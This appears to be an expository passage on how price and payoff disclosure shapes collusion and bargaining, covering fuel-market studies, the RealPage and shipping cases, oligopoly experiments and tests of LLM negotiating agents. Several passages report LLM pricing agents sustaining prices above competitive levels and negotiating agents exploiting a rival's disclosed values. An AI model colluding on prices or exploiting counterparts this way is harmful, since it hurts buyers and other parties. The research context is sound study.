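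The authority expected more competition. But Informed Sources sent people out to record Coles' prices by hand, so the other four retailers could still see most of them every day, while Coles lost its detailed view of theirs. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023) found in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* that margins in Melbourne rose by 5.9 cents a litre at Coles and 3.4 cents at its rivals, increases of roughly half.

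Their explanation is that a seller who can't react quickly is committed to its price. Suppose two stations with no costs stand at opposite ends of a road, with buyers spread evenly between them, and travelling the whole road costs a buyer 8. If both stations set prices at the same time, each charges 8 and earns an average of 4 per buyer on the road. If one sets its price first and the other can respond, the first charges 12 and the second charges 10. The first station charges more because it knows its rival will respond by raising its price too. It earns 4.5 per buyer on the road, while the second earns 6.25 because it undercuts the first and takes more of the buyers.

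Coles behaved much like the first station. It changed its prices less often, and the share of surveyed Melbourne households that named it as their usual retailer fell from 44 percent in 2015 to 30 percent in 2017. Byrne and colleagues estimate that its daily profits rose by 4 percent, while its rivals' rose by 38 to 77 percent.

The study compares prices before and after Coles left and has no unaffected city as a control. Prices followed a similar pattern in Sydney, but Coles lost its access there too. Coles also changed its pricing in March, a month before the contract ended, possibly because it lost the data before it stopped supplying its own. Still, the change was sudden and lasted more than two years, and Byrne and colleagues found no other major shock to the market at the time.

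This seems to contradict *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, in which hiding the rival's prices from one agent lowered the average price. But the LLM agents had already been keeping prices well above the competitive level, while Melbourne's retailers regularly undercut each other until their margins reached zero, then raised prices and started again. A seller that stops reacting to its rivals may therefore weaken collusion in one market and reduce undercutting in another.

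A German rule from April 2026 may have had a similar effect. It made prices more predictable by letting stations raise them only at noon. Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*, compared the two weeks before the change with the two weeks after and found that average margins rose, even though the rule made it easier to search for low prices. This may be because a station that cuts its price must now wait until noon to raise it again. The period was short and energy costs were high, so this is early evidence.

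### Why the results differ

| Market | What changed for sellers | What changed for buyers | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish concrete | They could see rivals' secret discounts | They could see the same figures | None | Prices up 15–20% |
| Chilean petrol | They could check rivals' prices online | They had a website and an app, but used them little in many areas | Areas that joined later | Margins up 9% |
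| German petrol | Little, as they already watched rivals | They had many apps and websites | France | Petrol down 2.7%, diesel down 1.8% |
| Israeli supermarkets | They could see every price online | They saw press surveys and advertisements | Four groups of products | Prices down 4–5% |
| Melbourne petrol | Coles lost data that its rivals kept | Almost nothing | Before and after | Margins up 3.4–5.9 cents a litre |

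The first four rows fit the theory. Prices rose where publication gave sellers a better view of each other and many buyers made little use of the data. They fell where the information reached buyers, either directly or through someone who used it for them. The Melbourne case shows that taking information away from one seller can also raise prices.

Chile and Germany introduced similar rules for the same product, but differed in what stations already knew, how widely apps spread and much else. With so few cases, we can't be sure which difference mattered most. Bernhardt, Breiderhoff and Dewenter (2025), in *New Evidence on Price Effects of Transparency Regulations in European Fuel Markets*, found that results varied even between neighbouring countries. French rules made no notable difference to prices. In Austria, a 2011 law initially lowered petrol prices, but later transparency measures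 reversed this and raised them.

The comparison of German petrol and diesel comes closest to isolating one cause, because only the buyers differed. No study changes what all sellers know about each other while keeping buyers' information the same. A platform could run that experiment by showing all prices to buyers, or to software that shops for them, while limiting how easily sellers can collect the prices.

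A platform could also show buyers only some of the prices. *Market Transparency and Consumer Search* (Martin, 2020) fits a model to the German petrol market and estimates that drivers would do best if they saw only the cheapest 20 percent of prices, because stations would compete for a place on the list. Drivers would spend 1.2 percent less, although some would miss a station that suited them better. A platform would need to test this prediction.

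### How the law treats shared prices

Competition law distinguishes between kinds of shared information. As Byrne and colleagues explain, US authorities judge information sharing case by case, while EU law treats sharing future prices as a restriction of competition in itself.

The main US case about pricing software concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department and eight states sued the company in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave the software confidential data about their leases and received recommendations based on each other's data. The department later added six large landlords to the case. In November 2025 it filed a proposed settlement with RealPage for a federal court to approve.

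Under the proposed terms, the software can't use competitors' non-public data when it recommends a rent. RealPage can still train its models on such data if the data is at least 12 months old, but the models can't estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state. The company must also remove or redesign features that limited rent decreases or aligned competing landlords' rents, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

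The Danish case suggests that a delay alone would offer limited protection, since concrete prices rose even though the published figures were three months old. Patient sellers can sustain collusion through much longer delays. Aggregation probably helps more, because a state-wide estimate can't show a landlord which nearby rival has lowered its rents. The ban on using competitors' non-public data in recommendations goes further, since it keeps one landlord's confidential discounts out of the rents the software suggests to another.

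But the terms restrict only non-public data, and landlords advertise many rents openly. The GPT-4 agents in the study by Fish and colleagues reached high prices after seeing only their rivals' posted prices. A rule about confidential data wouldn't prevent that kind of collusion.

The European Commission's case against 14 container shipping lines concerned their announcements of future prices. The lines regularly announced increases several weeks ahead, giving the size of the increase but not the full new price, and they weren't bound by what they announced. The Commission was concerned that customers learned little from the announcements, while each line could find out whether its competitors would follow before it risked losing business. Australia's competition authority had a similar concern about petrol retailers.

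In July 2016 the Commission made commitments by the lines legally binding, without deciding whether the lines had broken the law. The lines agreed to stop announcing price increases without giving the full price. Each announced price had to include the main charges, such as the base rate and fuel, and the line couldn't charge more than that during the stated period. The lines also couldn't announce a price more than 31 days before it took effect.

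A line could still announce a high price and then lower it, since the announced figure was only a maximum. But customers usually start booking in large numbers about a month ahead, so a line that waited to see whether others would follow risked losing orders. The commitments therefore made announcements more useful to buyers and riskier to use as signals to competitors. They applied from December 2016 to December 2019.

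## Telling competitors what each other earns

None of those price lists showed what the sellers earned. A platform usually knows each seller's earnings and could show them to the other sellers, for instance on a leaderboard. The builder of a team of agents could likewise show each agent the others' scores. In laboratory markets with three or more sellers, showing sellers each other's earnings has on average made them compete harder, although a designer might expect the extra information to help them collude.

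### Two uses for a rival's profit

An agent that knows its rivals' profits can work out what would be best for all of them together. In the two-seller market, a seller with a table of its own profit at each pair of quantities can find its best reply to anything the rival does. To find the pair that maximizes joint profit, it needs the rival's profit at each pair as well. Those figures also show how much a deviation would cost the rival.

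If the sellers are identical, each can get the rival's figures from its own table by swapping the two quantities. The designer gives them new information only if they differ, for example in their costs.

An agent can also skip the calculation and copy whoever earned the most. The table shows what happens if both sellers start at the Nash outcome, seller A occasionally tries selling one more unit, and seller B copies A whenever A earned more.

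| A and B sell | Price | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 and 4 | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| 5 and 5 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 and 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 and 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A's move from 4 units to 5 is a mistake because it lowers A's profit from 16 to 15. But B's profit falls further, to 12, so A now earns more than B. Both sellers get the same price and have the same costs, so whoever sells more earns more as long as the price is above cost. Comparing their profits doesn't show that A's extra unit lowered the price for both.

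Vega Redondo (1996), in *The evolution of walrasian behavior*, proved a general version of this result. In his model, firms that choose quantities tend to copy successful behaviour and occasionally try something else. In the long run, they all produce the competitive quantity, at which the price equals the cost of making one more unit.

In the two-seller market, the price is zero when both sell the competitive quantity, 6. A seller who cuts back to 5 raises the price to 1 and earns 5, but the other earns 6, so nobody copies the cut. A single experiment can also take the sellers from a cartel to a price of zero. If both sell 3 and one jumps to 6, it earns 18 and the other earns 9. The other then copies it, and both earn nothing. Leaving the competitive quantity would take at least two experiments at once, so if experiments are rare, the sellers spend almost all their time there.

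Agents that try to beat each other reach the same outcome. A seller whose goal is its own profit minus its rival's maximises *q*(12 − *q*) − *r*(12 − *r*), which is largest at *q* = 6 whatever the rival does. Two agents with this goal also have no reason to collude, because one agent's lead is the other's deficit. A designer who rewards sellers for how much they out-earn a rival would therefore push the price down to cost.

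The same arithmetic gives a bad result for the two task agents on the shared server. If each copies the one with the higher payoff, they end up submitting 6 jobs each, which makes every job worthless. Their combined payoff falls from 32 to 0, whereas total welfare in the market rises from 64 to 72. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extends Vega Redondo's result to a wider class of games that includes the use of common resources.

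The theorem depends on the sellers having identical costs. Suppose B now pays 1 for each unit it makes while A still pays nothing. If both sell 5, A earns 10 and B earns 5. If A then cuts back to 4, A earns 12 and B earns 10. A still has the higher profit, so B copies the cut, which raises the price. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) proved in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* that with even the slightest cost difference, every outcome in which all firms choose the same quantity keeps recurring in the long run. But in their laboratory test, the competitive outcome still predicted people's behavior well.

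### Experiments with quantities and prices

In 1963 Lawrence Fouraker and Sidney Siegel published experiments on a market much like the two-seller example, with quantities five times as large. Gates and Westcott describe the design and reanalyse the data in *Extended optima and equilibria for continuous games, III. Comparison with bargaining experiments* (1981). Participants chose quantities for 25 rounds without talking. Everyone had a table of their own profit for each combination of quantities. In one version, the table also listed what the competition would earn. Sixteen pairs and eleven trios played each version.

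Among the pairs who saw only their own profits, 14 of 16 had a total output near the Nash level in round 24. Among those who also saw the rival's profits, choices were spread across the joint-profit level, the Nash level and the zero-profit level. Gates and Westcott suggest that the extra information may have obscured the obvious strategy, or led players to try subtler ways of cooperating or competing. We would expect this spread if some pairs used the table to find the joint-profit level and others used it to try to outdo their rival.

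Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2000) report in *Does information about competitors’ actions increase or decrease competition in experimental oligopoly* that the trios' total output was close to the Nash level when players weren't told their rivals' profits, and more competitive when they were.

Huck and colleagues then ran their own comparison with groups of four sellers over 40 rounds. Everyone knew the demand and costs, and had an on-screen calculator that could find the best reply to the others' choices. After each round, half the groups saw only the average choice of the other sellers. The rest also saw what each rival had chosen and earned. The sellers chose quantities in some groups and prices in others, with six groups for each combination of feedback and market type. The goods were close but imperfect substitutes, whereas an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Huck, Normann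 and Oechssler (1998), used identical goods for the quantity market.

| Market, last 20 rounds | Average or total only | Each rival's choice and profit too | Joint-profit | Nash | Copying the top earner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical goods, total quantity | 82.6 | 91.6 | 49.5 | 79.2 | 99 |
| Similar goods, quantity per seller | 74.7 | 83.4 | 49.7 | 74.5 | 89.4 |
| Similar goods, price | 45.2 | 41.3 | 151 | 39.3 | 31.8 |

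In both quantity markets, output with the extra information was about 60 percent of the way from the Nash level to the level pure copying would produce. With similar goods, every group that saw rivals' figures sold more than every group that didn't, and the average price fell from 76 to 52. No group came close to colluding.

When sellers chose prices, the difference was small and not statistically significant. Huck and colleagues suggest that people are more reluctant to copy a low price than a high output, because they can see at once that a low price reduces their profit on each unit. Selling more also reduces profit per unit, but less obviously, because it does so by lowering the market price.

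Individual decisions support this explanation. In the quantity market with similar goods, half the decisions made with full information were within 10 percent of the top earner's last choice, while only a third were that close to the best reply. In the price market, best replies matched behaviour slightly better than copying did.

In these experiments, the groups that saw each rival's profit also saw each rival's choice, so their effects can't be separated. Huck and colleagues describe a study of three-seller markets by Theo Offerman, Jan Potters and Joep Sonnemans that did separate them. Competition was milder when participants saw only each rival's quantity than when they also saw each rival's profit. This suggests that seeing profits matters, although the differences in that study were small.

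It is surprising that showing sellers their rivals' profits matters at all, because when sellers are identical, anyone who knows what a rival sold can calculate what it earned. Showing the figure mostly draws attention to it, much as a sentence about undercutting steered the GPT-4 agents in the study by Fish and colleagues without telling them anything new. In another experiment that Huck and colleagues describe, all participants had the same information, but it was presented differently. Competition tended to be stronger when the presentation emphasised rivals' actions and profits over the structure of the market.

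### Information about the market itself

Gürerk and Selten (2010), in *The Effect of Payoff Tables on Experimental Oligopoly Behavior*, summarise the two main results of a related 1999 study of four-seller markets by Huck, Normann and Oechssler. Markets tended to be less competitive when participants knew more about demand and costs, and more competitive when they knew more about rivals' quantities and profits. Knowing demand and costs helps sellers calculate what they could earn, while knowing rivals' quantities and profits lets them compare earnings.

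Gürerk and Selten tested a simple calculation aid, a printed table showing a seller's profit for every combination of its own output and its competitors' total. They ran 60 groups of two, three or four sellers for 100 rounds and gave the table to half the groups. Sellers had no costs, and the price was 60 minus total output. After every round, all sellers saw each rival's quantity and profit, so they could copy the top earner.

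The table's effect was clearest in the first five rounds, when 49 percent of the quantities that participants with a table chose were closer to the collusive level than to the other benchmarks, compared with 29 percent without one. The gap then narrowed for pairs, because those without a table also learned to produce less. The effect was largest for trios, which produced about 20 percent less with the table.

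By rounds 61 to 90, 11 of the 30 groups with a table were colluding, compared with 8 of the 30 without. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. The two conditions also had almost the same number of highly competitive groups, 11 and 12. The table therefore seems to have helped people find the collusive outcome sooner, without reliably determining whether they ended up colluding or competing.

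Participants copied each other less often here than in the experiments by Huck and colleagues. When they could have copied a more successful rival, they did so exactly only about 10 percent of the time, with or without the table. The most common rule that Gürerk and Selten could identify was to choose the quantity that would bring total output to the joint-profit level. They note that the market's simple demand and lack of costs may have made this quantity easy to find. People may therefore copy less when they can easily work out something better.

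Payoff tables can also reduce cooperation. Gürerk and Selten cite an experiment by Gary Charness and colleagues in which employers chose wages and workers chose how much effort to give in return. Payoff tables significantly lowered both wages and effort. Seeing every payoff may have made the selfish choice more obvious than the cooperative one.

### After the first 50 rounds

Most of these experiments lasted between 25 and 100 rounds. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013) studied the effect of much more practice. They had 72 students play 1,200 four-second rounds in groups of two or three. The students knew nothing about demand or costs except that everyone faced the same conditions. After each round, a graph showed what every seller in the group had chosen and earned. The students met new rivals after rounds 400 and 800.

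In this market, buyers always spent 120 in total and each unit cost 10 to make, so the sellers' combined profit was highest when each sold the minimum the rules allowed, 0.1 units.

| Median per seller | Quantity, two sellers | Profit, two sellers | Quantity, three sellers | Profit, three sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1–50 | 4.54 | 23.7 | 3.46 | 16.5 |
| Rounds 1–400 | 3.17 | 35.5 | 3.11 | 18.7 |
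| Rounds 401–800 | 0.57 | 63.1 | 2.74 | 21.2 |
| Rounds 801–1,200 | 0.28 | 68.5 | 2.08 | 26.7 |
| *Price equals cost* | 6 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| *Nash* | 3 | 40 | 2.67 | 23.3 |
| *Joint-profit* | 0.1 | 69 | 0.1 | 49 |

For the first 50 rounds, the students competed as fiercely as participants in earlier studies had. Output then fell below the Nash level and kept falling. By the last 400 rounds, the typical pair was close to full collusion, and the typical trio was producing well below the Nash quantity.

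Friedman and colleagues estimated which rules the students were following. At first, the students moved about 60 percent of the way from their own last quantity towards the largest producer's. By the last 50 rounds, this effect was no longer statistically significant, and they moved towards the average of the others' quantities instead. Throughout, they also tended to keep changing their quantity in the same direction if the last change had raised their profit, and to reverse direction if it had lowered it.

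Matching the others can sustain a cartel, though it sounds as naive as copying the top earner. In the original two-seller market, a seller who expects its rival to match every change in effect chooses the quantity for both. If each sells *q*, it earns *q*(12 − 2*q*), which is largest when *q* is 3. If it sells more than that, the rival soon does the same and the gain disappears. If it cuts back again, the rival follows. Matching therefore both punishes overselling and restores collusion, without either seller planning it.

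The students got better at colluding. Among pairs, the average spell of collusion grew from 24 rounds in the first 400 to 174 in the last 400. The time they took to resume colluding after one of them broke away fell from 68 rounds to 14. They improved without learning the theory. In a paid quiz after some sessions, nobody recognised that a seller at the Nash quantity would earn less by selling more if the others stayed at that quantity.

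Every group saw rivals' profits, so the experiment can't show whether that information eventually helped collusion or merely failed to prevent it. The medians also hide some pairs that were still competing in the last 400 rounds, when pairs sold an average of 1.34, far above the median of 0.28. The study didn't test groups of four or more, in which collusion is usually much rarer.

This result is still a warning for designers who publish profits to keep agents competing. The first 50 rounds took less than four minutes, compared with over an hour in earlier experiments, but behaviour was similar. The number of rounds therefore seems to matter more than how long people have to think. Software agents can play 1,200 rounds quickly, and a test that stops after 50 might end just before fierce competition begins to fade.

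### Comparing 89 studies

The meta-study by Fiala and Suetens is the broadest check of whether the pattern holds in shorter games. It combines 71 studies of public goods (5,565 participants) and 18 studies of markets (1,339 participants). All the studies used fixed groups of at least three people in identical positions, who chose simultaneously, couldn't communicate and played for money over a limited number of rounds.

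For markets, Fiala and Suetens measured the degree of collusion as

(average choice − Nash choice) / (joint-profit choice − Nash choice).

This is the usual collusion index, calculated from prices or quantities. It is negative when sellers compete harder than in the Nash outcome. If the two sellers in the earlier example each sold 5, the index would be (5 − 4)/(3 − 4), or −1.

The degree of collusion averaged −0.53 when participants saw what each member of their group earned, and about 0 when they didn't. In the two-seller market, −0.53 would mean that each seller sold about 4.5 units instead of 4, which would lower the price from 4 to about 2.9. Fiala and Suetens estimated that showing individual earnings reduced the degree of collusion by 0.40 to 0.78, depending on which other feedback and market features they controlled for.

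Showing earnings also reduced contributions to public goods. Suppose four people have 10 each, and every unit paid into a shared pot returns 0.5 to each of them. If three pay in everything and one pays nothing, each gets 15 back, so the one who paid nothing ends up with 25 and the others with 15. The person who contributes least always earns most, so copying the top earner leads to an empty pot and 10 each, instead of the 20 each they would get if everyone paid in everything.

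In the experiments, participants contributed about 12 percentage points less of their money when they saw each other's earnings. This estimate controls for how much of each contribution every member gets back, and the effect isn't statistically significant without that control. Fiala and Suetens also excluded 12 groups of results from games in which that return was unusually high (0.7 or more). Participants in these games tended to see both choices and earnings or neither, which made it hard to separate their effects. In the remaining sample, seeing earnings lowered contributions by 17 to 18 points, and the result no longer depended on the control.

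Telling agents what each other earns therefore weakens cooperation even when the designer wants them to cooperate. If a marketplace publishes each seller's profit, prices may fall, but if a team leader posts each agent's score, the agents may help the team less.

Showing what others chose had the opposite effect, raising contributions by about 6 points and the degree of collusion by about 0.5 after controlling for other feedback and features of the game. If we add these estimates to those for earnings, showing both choices and earnings lowers contributions by about 6 points and the degree of collusion by about 0.15, much less than the raw gap of 0.53, compared with showing neither. In markets, showing only the total or average of the others' choices also seemed to increase collusion, by 0.3 to 0.4.

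The result for earnings is the most robust of these. Journals might prefer to publish experiments in which feedback made a difference, so Fiala and Suetens repeated the analysis without the studies that had themselves varied feedback. This removed about half the market data. The effect of showing earnings remained, but the increase in collusion from showing totals or averages disappeared.

The reason for the effect is less certain. Copying is one possible explanation, but seeing everyone's earnings may also make people focus on money, or notice inequality and lose interest in cooperating. Participants knew in advance what feedback they would get, so a change in how they saw the game might have shown up in the first round. In public-goods games, expecting to see everyone's earnings had no effect on first-round contributions, which suggests that people had to see the earnings before they reacted.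 The first-round estimate for markets is too imprecise to show whether the same is true there.

Several features of the data limit what it can tell a designer:

- The meta-study excludes pairs, which collude much more easily than larger groups. Most of the experiments with LLM sellers use pairs.
- Market studies that showed rivals' earnings usually showed their choices too, so the separate estimates for markets depend on a small number of studies.
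- The games had a limited number of rounds, most had far fewer than the 1,200 in the experiment by Friedman and colleagues, and the meta-study can't show whether the effect lasts.
- Nobody could talk. Fiala and Suetens cite one market experiment in which participants could make explicit agreements, and there earnings information led to more collusion.

### What LLM agents might do with the figures

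The LLM pricing experiments described earlier leave this question open. Fish and colleagues didn't tell their agents what the rival earned, and the agents in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* saw the rival's prices but only their own profits. An LLM agent might be better than a student at using a rival's profits to find the joint-profit outcome. But many people who had a calculator for finding their best reply still copied the top earner, so an agent that can calculate its best reply won't necessarily do so.

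In a simulation by Willis and colleagues, users could copy the model and disposition of higher-earning users between games. The agents themselves saw only how many others had cooperated. Selfish agents spread through the large groups, and welfare collapsed. The same effect can therefore still occur when a designer keeps earnings out of the prompts, if the agents' owners can see a leaderboard.

A researcher could test how LLM sellers respond by putting them in groups of three or four, showing them their rivals' choices in every condition, and adding the rivals' profits in only half. Giving the sellers different costs would make the test more informative, because the profits would then contain information that the choices don't. The agents' written plans could show whether they were looking for a better joint outcome or trying to catch up with the leader.

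## Telling negotiating agents each other's exact values

Before they act, negotiating agents could use information about what a deal is worth to the other side. A buyer's agent may know that its user hopes to pay $500 but would go up to $1,000. If a platform tells the seller's agent about the $1,000 limit, that agent learns whether a deal is possible, but also how much it can demand.

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) calls these two uses value discovery and value capture. A market that fits the paper's design shows how the two conflict. Agent A has four units of X and one of Y, while agent B has one unit of X and four of Y. A values each unit of X at 45 and each unit of Y at 55, while B values them at 95 and 5.

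| Deal | A gains | B gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four X for four Y | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| One X for four Y | 175 | 75 | 250 |

If A knows only that B prefers X, it can see that an equal swap would help both of them, but not whether B would give up four Y for one X. With B's exact values, A can see that B would still gain from that deal, so A can demand it and earn 135 more, while the total falls by 150.

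Tests of negotiating agents often score skill at creating value separately from skill at claiming it. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) ran a competition in which 253 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents, and measured both the total value of each deal and how much of it each agent claimed.

### Three markets and three levels of disclosure

Erdogan and colleagues tested ten models, in most cases against copies of themselves. They told every agent to maximise its own gains and used three settings:

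- In trade, two agents exchanged up to eight messages about swapping two resources, in 90 markets like the one above.
- In bargaining, a seller and a buyer took turns to propose a price for one item, with a limit of two, four or six messages. They used 15 pairs of costs and values, all of which left room for a deal.
- In a double auction, where buyers and sellers both name prices, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price without seeing the others'. There were 30 markets.

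Within each setting, the rules and instructions stayed the same, and only the information about the other agents changed.

| Setting | Least | Coarse | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | Own values | Also which resource the other prefers | Also the other's exact values |
| Bargaining | Own value or cost | Also that a profitable price exists | The exact value and cost |
| Double auction | Own value or cost | Also the order of buyers by value and sellers by cost | Also all exact values and costs |

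Realised performance measures how close the agents came to the best possible outcome. In trade and auctions, it is the share of the maximum total gains that they achieved. In bargaining, every deal between the same two agents creates the same total gain, so the measure scores how evenly they divide it. With cost *c*, value *v* and price *p*, the score is

4(*v* − *p*)(*p* − *c*)/(*v* − *c*)².

An equal split scores 1, and no deal scores 0. If the seller's cost is 40 and the buyer's value is 80, a price of 60 scores 1 and a price of 75 scores 0.44.

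Erdogan and colleagues also scored the best offer either agent proposed, counting only offers that left neither side worse off than no deal. Suppose one agent in the example above proposes the equal swap, but the two settle on one X for four Y. The best offer would score 100 percent and the outcome 62.5 percent, because the agents found the best trade but lost part of its value while bargaining over their shares.

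### Trading resources

Exact values helped some models and hurt others. The table shows the share of possible gains that four of the models achieved.

| Model | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 achieved nearly all the possible gains when they knew only which resource the other agent preferred, so knowing the exact values could help them only a little. With the same information, Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna missed more than a quarter of the gains. When Sonnet 5 knew the exact values, it proposed better trades and both sides gained.

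Erdogan and colleagues measured value capture by counting counteroffers that raised the proposer's gain but lowered the total gain. In markets where agent B had more scope to do this, GPT-6 Sol's average rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation under full disclosure. B's gain rose by 11.1 percent of the maximum total, while A's fell by 22.5 percent. But GPT-6 Luna also made more of these counteroffers and still achieved higher total gains, so their number alone doesn't predict the outcome.

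The prompt encouraged hard bargaining. It told agents to seek the best deal for themselves that the other side would probably accept, and that equal gains were not an objective. It also told agents with exact values to calculate the other side's gain from each serious option. Agents with gentler instructions might use the same values less aggressively.

### Bargaining over a price

Full disclosure often led to more deals but made them less equal. With a limit of four messages, GPT-5.1's agreement rate rose from 70 to 93 percent, while the average score of its deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24. With six messages, Grok 4.7's agreement rate rose from 80 to 100 percent, while the score of its deals fell from 0.89 to 0.17. These changes would suit a designer who only wants profitable deals to go through, but not one who wants buyers and sellers to share the gains.

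The order of moves explains much of the inequality. When the agents exchange only two messages, the first names a price and the second can only accept or reject it. When GPT-5.1 played the seller and moved first, it took 69 percent of the gain under coarse disclosure and 97 percent when it knew the buyer's exact value. When the seller moved second, its share fell from 27 percent to almost nothing.

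With more messages, the second agent could make a counteroffer. Under full disclosure, GPT-6 Sol's deals scored 0.06 with two messages and 0.83 with six. With six messages, full disclosure improved the overall score, which counts failed negotiations as 0, for seven of the ten models.

People can respond to the same kind of information by dividing their expected winnings more equally. In *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Malouf (1982) describe their 1979 experiment, in which pairs of people divided 100 lottery tickets that each gave a 1 percent chance of winning a prize. In one game, the prize was $1.25 for one player and $3.75 for the other. Players who knew only their own prize split the tickets almost equally. When both knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize received about 35 more tickets on average. A gap of 50 would have made their expected winnings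 equal.

A second experiment used chips worth 1 cent to one player and 3 cents to the other, and full information again moved the deals towards equal earnings. Only 7 of the 184 games ended without agreement, and information did not significantly affect that number.

Roth and Malouf told the players in this experiment to maximise their own earnings, much as Erdogan and colleagues told their agents. But the players had up to 12 minutes to send messages and make offers in any order, so neither player had the bargaining power of an agent making a single final offer. Erdogan and colleagues also told their LLM agents that equality and fairness carried no reward.

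Who has the information also matters. Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, set out to separate the effects of what each bargainer knows. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, summarises a version with prizes of $5 and $20. Players split the lottery tickets about equally unless the player with the $5 prize knew both prizes, in which case the deals moved more than halfway towards equal expected winnings.

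In the experiments Crawford reviews, between 8 and 33 percent of negotiations failed. Failures were most common when both players knew enough to argue for more than one fair split, or when they weren't sure what the other knew. Extra information can therefore give people competing ideas of a fair deal.

### How an auction can miss a trade

An example is a small double auction with two buyers, who value the item at 90 and 70, and two sellers, whose costs are 10 and 30. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest. Each pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. The auction stops at the first pair that fails this test. If both pairs trade, the total gain is 80 + 40 = 120.

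First suppose that each participant knows only their own value or cost and thinks everyone else's could be anywhere from 0 to 100. In 1983 Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed this problem for a single buyer and seller. In one equilibrium, the buyer bids two-thirds of its value plus 8.3, and the seller asks for two-thirds of its cost plus 25. The table applies these formulas to our four participants.

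| Participant | Value or cost | Price with private figures | Price if the second pair overreaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | 90 | 68.3 | 68.3 |
| Buyer 2 | 70 | 55 | 40 |
| Seller 1 | 10 | 31.7 | 31.7 |
| Seller 2 | 30 | 45 | 60 |

With private figures, both pairs trade at 50 and achieve the full gain of 120.

If everyone sees all the values and costs, buyer 2 knows that seller 2 would profit from any price above 30, so it bids 40, hoping to keep 30 of the 40 at stake. Seller 2 knows that buyer 2 could pay up to 70, so it asks for 60, hoping to keep 30 as well. They don't trade, and the total gain falls to 80. If buyer 1 and seller 1 also each try to keep three-quarters of the gain from their trade, buyer 1 bids 30 and seller 1 asks for 70. The highest bid is then 40 and the lowest asking price is 60, so nobody trades.

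Both of the second pair's prices could be sensible. Bidding 40 is buyer 2's best reply if seller 2 asks for 40, and asking for 60 is seller 2's best reply if buyer 2 bids 60. They fail to trade because they expect different prices. Crawford describes the general problem as a demand game, in which two people each name their share and get nothing if the shares add up to more than the amount available. Many splits are equilibria, so players who know how much there is to divide still don't know which split to choose.

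Full disclosure lowered realised gains for most of the LLM agents. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 94.6 to 64.1 percent of the maximum, Grok 4.7 from 97.4 to 62.1 percent, GPT-5.1 from 98.9 to 91.0 percent, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 93.6 to 92.0 percent. Only Gemini 3.7 Flash improved. When Erdogan and colleagues mixed different models in the same auctions, disclosure lowered gains in all six combinations, by 5 to 15 percentage points.

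The auctions still paired the right buyers and sellers, but their prices didn't meet. If the profitable pairs had traded, they would have achieved more than 99 percent of the possible gains with every model. All the models ran at low reasoning effort, so agents that think for longer might foresee this mismatch.

Full disclosure did the most damage when the gains from trade were largest. When the least profitable worthwhile trade offered a gain of at least 35, nine of the ten models completed fewer trades. When that gain was 8 or less, several models completed more. The formulas from 1983 suggest why disclosure might help with small deals. Under those formulas, a buyer and seller who don't know each other's figures trade only if the gain is at least 25. A buyer who values the item at 70 would bid 55, and a seller with a cost of 50 would ask for 58.3, so they would miss a gain of 20. If they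 knew each other's figures, they could see that they must demand less to reach a deal.

People show a similar pattern. In *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2021) had buyers and sellers negotiate over three items, with values and costs between 0 and 33. Theory predicts that private information will block deals worth 8 or less. People completed 57 percent of these small deals when values and costs were private, and 81 percent when both sides knew them. But the extra information made large deals less likely, and overall efficiency didn't improve. Bochet and colleagues attribute the drop in large deals to greater risk-taking and conflicting ideas of fairness.

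Telling people only the total gain available was nearly as useful for small deals. People who knew the total completed 72 percent of these deals when they could make offers on several items together.

The chance to revise a price may also prevent missed trades. In *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction*, Kimbrough and Smyth (2018) ran auctions in which people knew everyone's values and costs and could improve their offers as the auction went on. By the fifth round, prices were generally close to the competitive level unless traders could move prices by holding back units. But in some of Vernon Smith's earlier experiments, sellers with full information held out for higher prices when the competitive price would have left them almost nothing.

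### Lower welfare without collusion

When agents knew each other's exact values, LLM sellers asked for more above their costs in all ten models, and buyers bid further below their values in nine of them. A designer who looked only at asking prices might suspect a seller cartel, but each agent set its price once, independently, and had no later round in which to punish anyone. The situation is different when sellers can talk to each other before setting prices.

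These losses came from individual demands, not from coordination. Colluding agents all expect to gain by holding back, but buyer 2 and seller 2 in the auction earn nothing from their standoff. Either could do better by giving way. Buyer 2, for example, would earn 10 if it raised its bid to 60. In trade, GPT-6 Sol's agent B gained at agent A's expense.

Lower welfare by itself is therefore not evidence of collusion. The designer also needs to check whether the suspected agents earned more as a group, and whether they rewarded each other for restraint or punished those that didn't show it. The remedies for collusion and failed bargaining also differ, since hiding past prices can't help agents whose first and only offers are incompatible.

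### When exact values help

With two resources, a ranking is enough to find a good trade. Erdogan and colleagues made the search harder by adding resources. With six, the agents could still achieve the maximum total gain by swapping everything they had more of. With ten, that swap achieved only 43 to 72 percent of the maximum because some transfers reduced the total gain.

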